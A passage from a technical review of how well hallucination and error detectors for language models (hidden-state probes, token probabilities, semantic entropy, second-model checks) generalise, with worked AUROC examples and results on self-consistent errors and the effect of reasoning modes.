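Other attempts to improve transfer have had more success. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024), training probes on many varied datasets helped them generalise to new tasks. *TriLens* (2026) measures how uncertain the next-token prediction is at each layer and trains a probe on those values. Its AUROC averaged 0.848 over 12 transfers between datasets and never fell below 0.79, while two earlier designs averaged 0.738 and 0.678. Transfer between language models was less successful in *CHORD* (2026), where detectors trained on one of three models did not work reliably on the other two, even though the models' hidden states had the same size.

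### Hard questions and wrong answers

Part of a probe's success may come from recognising difficult questions rather than wrong answers. Suppose a model answers an easy question and a hard question ten times each, and gets nine right on the easy one and one right on the hard one. A score that depends only on the question, and is higher for the easy one, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 answers but 0.5 among answers to the same question.

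Campos and colleagues found that when the programming language changed, the trained methods on Qwen3-Coder predicted verdicts with overall AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.73, but only about 0.62 among programs for the same problem. Probes that use only the question can't distinguish between its answers, so they can't help choose the best one. They can still help a supervisor decide which questions to send to a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model.

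As with image classifiers, the remaining error rate also depends on how common errors are. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers in a scientific domain and 2.5% in a common-sense domain contained hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). Suppose a supervisor rejected 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones in both domains. Of the answers it accepted, 77% would be wrong in the scientific domain and 0.6% in the common-sense domain. A developer who had tested the supervisor only on common-sense questions could not have guaranteed an error rate on scientific questions.

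### Which errors the probe has learned from

A designer can meet the 2019 condition of using no outlier data by training a probe on familiar questions. But the probe still needs labelled errors, and the errors chosen affect what it detects, just as outliers used for tuning do.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) separates two kinds of factual error. A model that has learned almost nothing about an obscure person may name a birthplace more or less at random. A model may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because its training data often mentions Obama and Chicago together. In the paper's example, the same association gives the right answer when someone asks where he studied. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises a related problem, in which frequent associations from the training data override the evidence in a prompt.

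The researchers distinguished the two kinds of error by blocking the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated if this changed the output more than it did for the average correct answer. With LLaMA-3-8B, existing detectors had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93 on unassociated errors and 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Some of this difference follows from the definition, which selects errors that resemble correct answers. But interventions at other points in the network also affected associated errors and correct answers in similar ways. The hidden states seem to show whether the model is recalling something rather than whether its answer is correct.

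Only 16% of the model's errors were associated, so a probe trained on those errors in their natural proportions would learn mostly from unassociated ones. But the mix depends on the subject. For the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. For the most viewed subjects, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. If the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 on unassociated errors and 0.60 on associated ones, its overall AUROC is about 0.90 on the least viewed subjects and 0.81 on the most viewed (assuming correct answers have similar scores in both groups). The probe would be less reliable on the subjects that users probably ask about most.

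Adding more associated errors to the training data may help only a little. When the researchers trained the model to refuse questions that led to associated errors, while still answering the questions it got right, it refused 33% of the questions it should have refused. When they did the same for unassociated errors, it refused 82%.

### Disagreement among sampled answers

Some signals avoid labelled errors altogether. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, so asking it the same question several times can produce different answers. Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread:

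entropy = −Σ_g q_g log q_g

where q_g is the share of answers in group g. If five of ten answers say Chicago, three say Honolulu and two say Boston, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten say Chicago, it is 0, even though the answer is wrong.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 sampled answers all mean the same as the model's most likely answer. They tested four models on trivia and science questions. The table shows the range of AUROCs when all the errors were self-consistent and when none were.

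| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Probe, same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |

Semantic entropy failed almost by definition. A self-consistent error has the lowest possible entropy, so no correct answer can have a lower one, and the AUROC cannot exceed 0.5 if the detector uses the same samples that were used to identify the errors. Differences in sampling or grouping presumably explain the values slightly above 0.5. Probes did better, but their training data included labelled errors of the same kind as those in the test. As the models got larger, other errors became much rarer, while self-consistent ones stayed about as common or increased slightly. Detectors based on disagreement between samples may therefore miss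 a growing share of the remaining errors.

Reasoning can also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning stage using the same weights. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. If three of four wrong answers are the same, for instance, three of the six possible pairs match and the chance is 0.5. Turning reasoning on raised this chance in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. It also rose in all nine comparisons limited to problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes.

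Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of eight answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average. A user would therefore see fewer errors, but agreement among answers would be weaker evidence against those that remained. Other label-free signals can change too. In the smaller model, a high probability for the answer predicted that it was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on, so a supervisor designed for one mode would have ranked the answers backwards in the other.

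A second language model can catch some of the errors that a model repeats, known as self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer to a second model, trained another probe on that model's hidden states and combined its score with the first probe's. On self-consistent errors from a dataset the probes had not trained on, this raised the AUROCs from 0.69–0.79 to 0.79–0.88. The second model provides a more independent check than another sample from the first, but not a fully independent one, because large corpora tend to cover the same facts and may well contain the same misconceptions.
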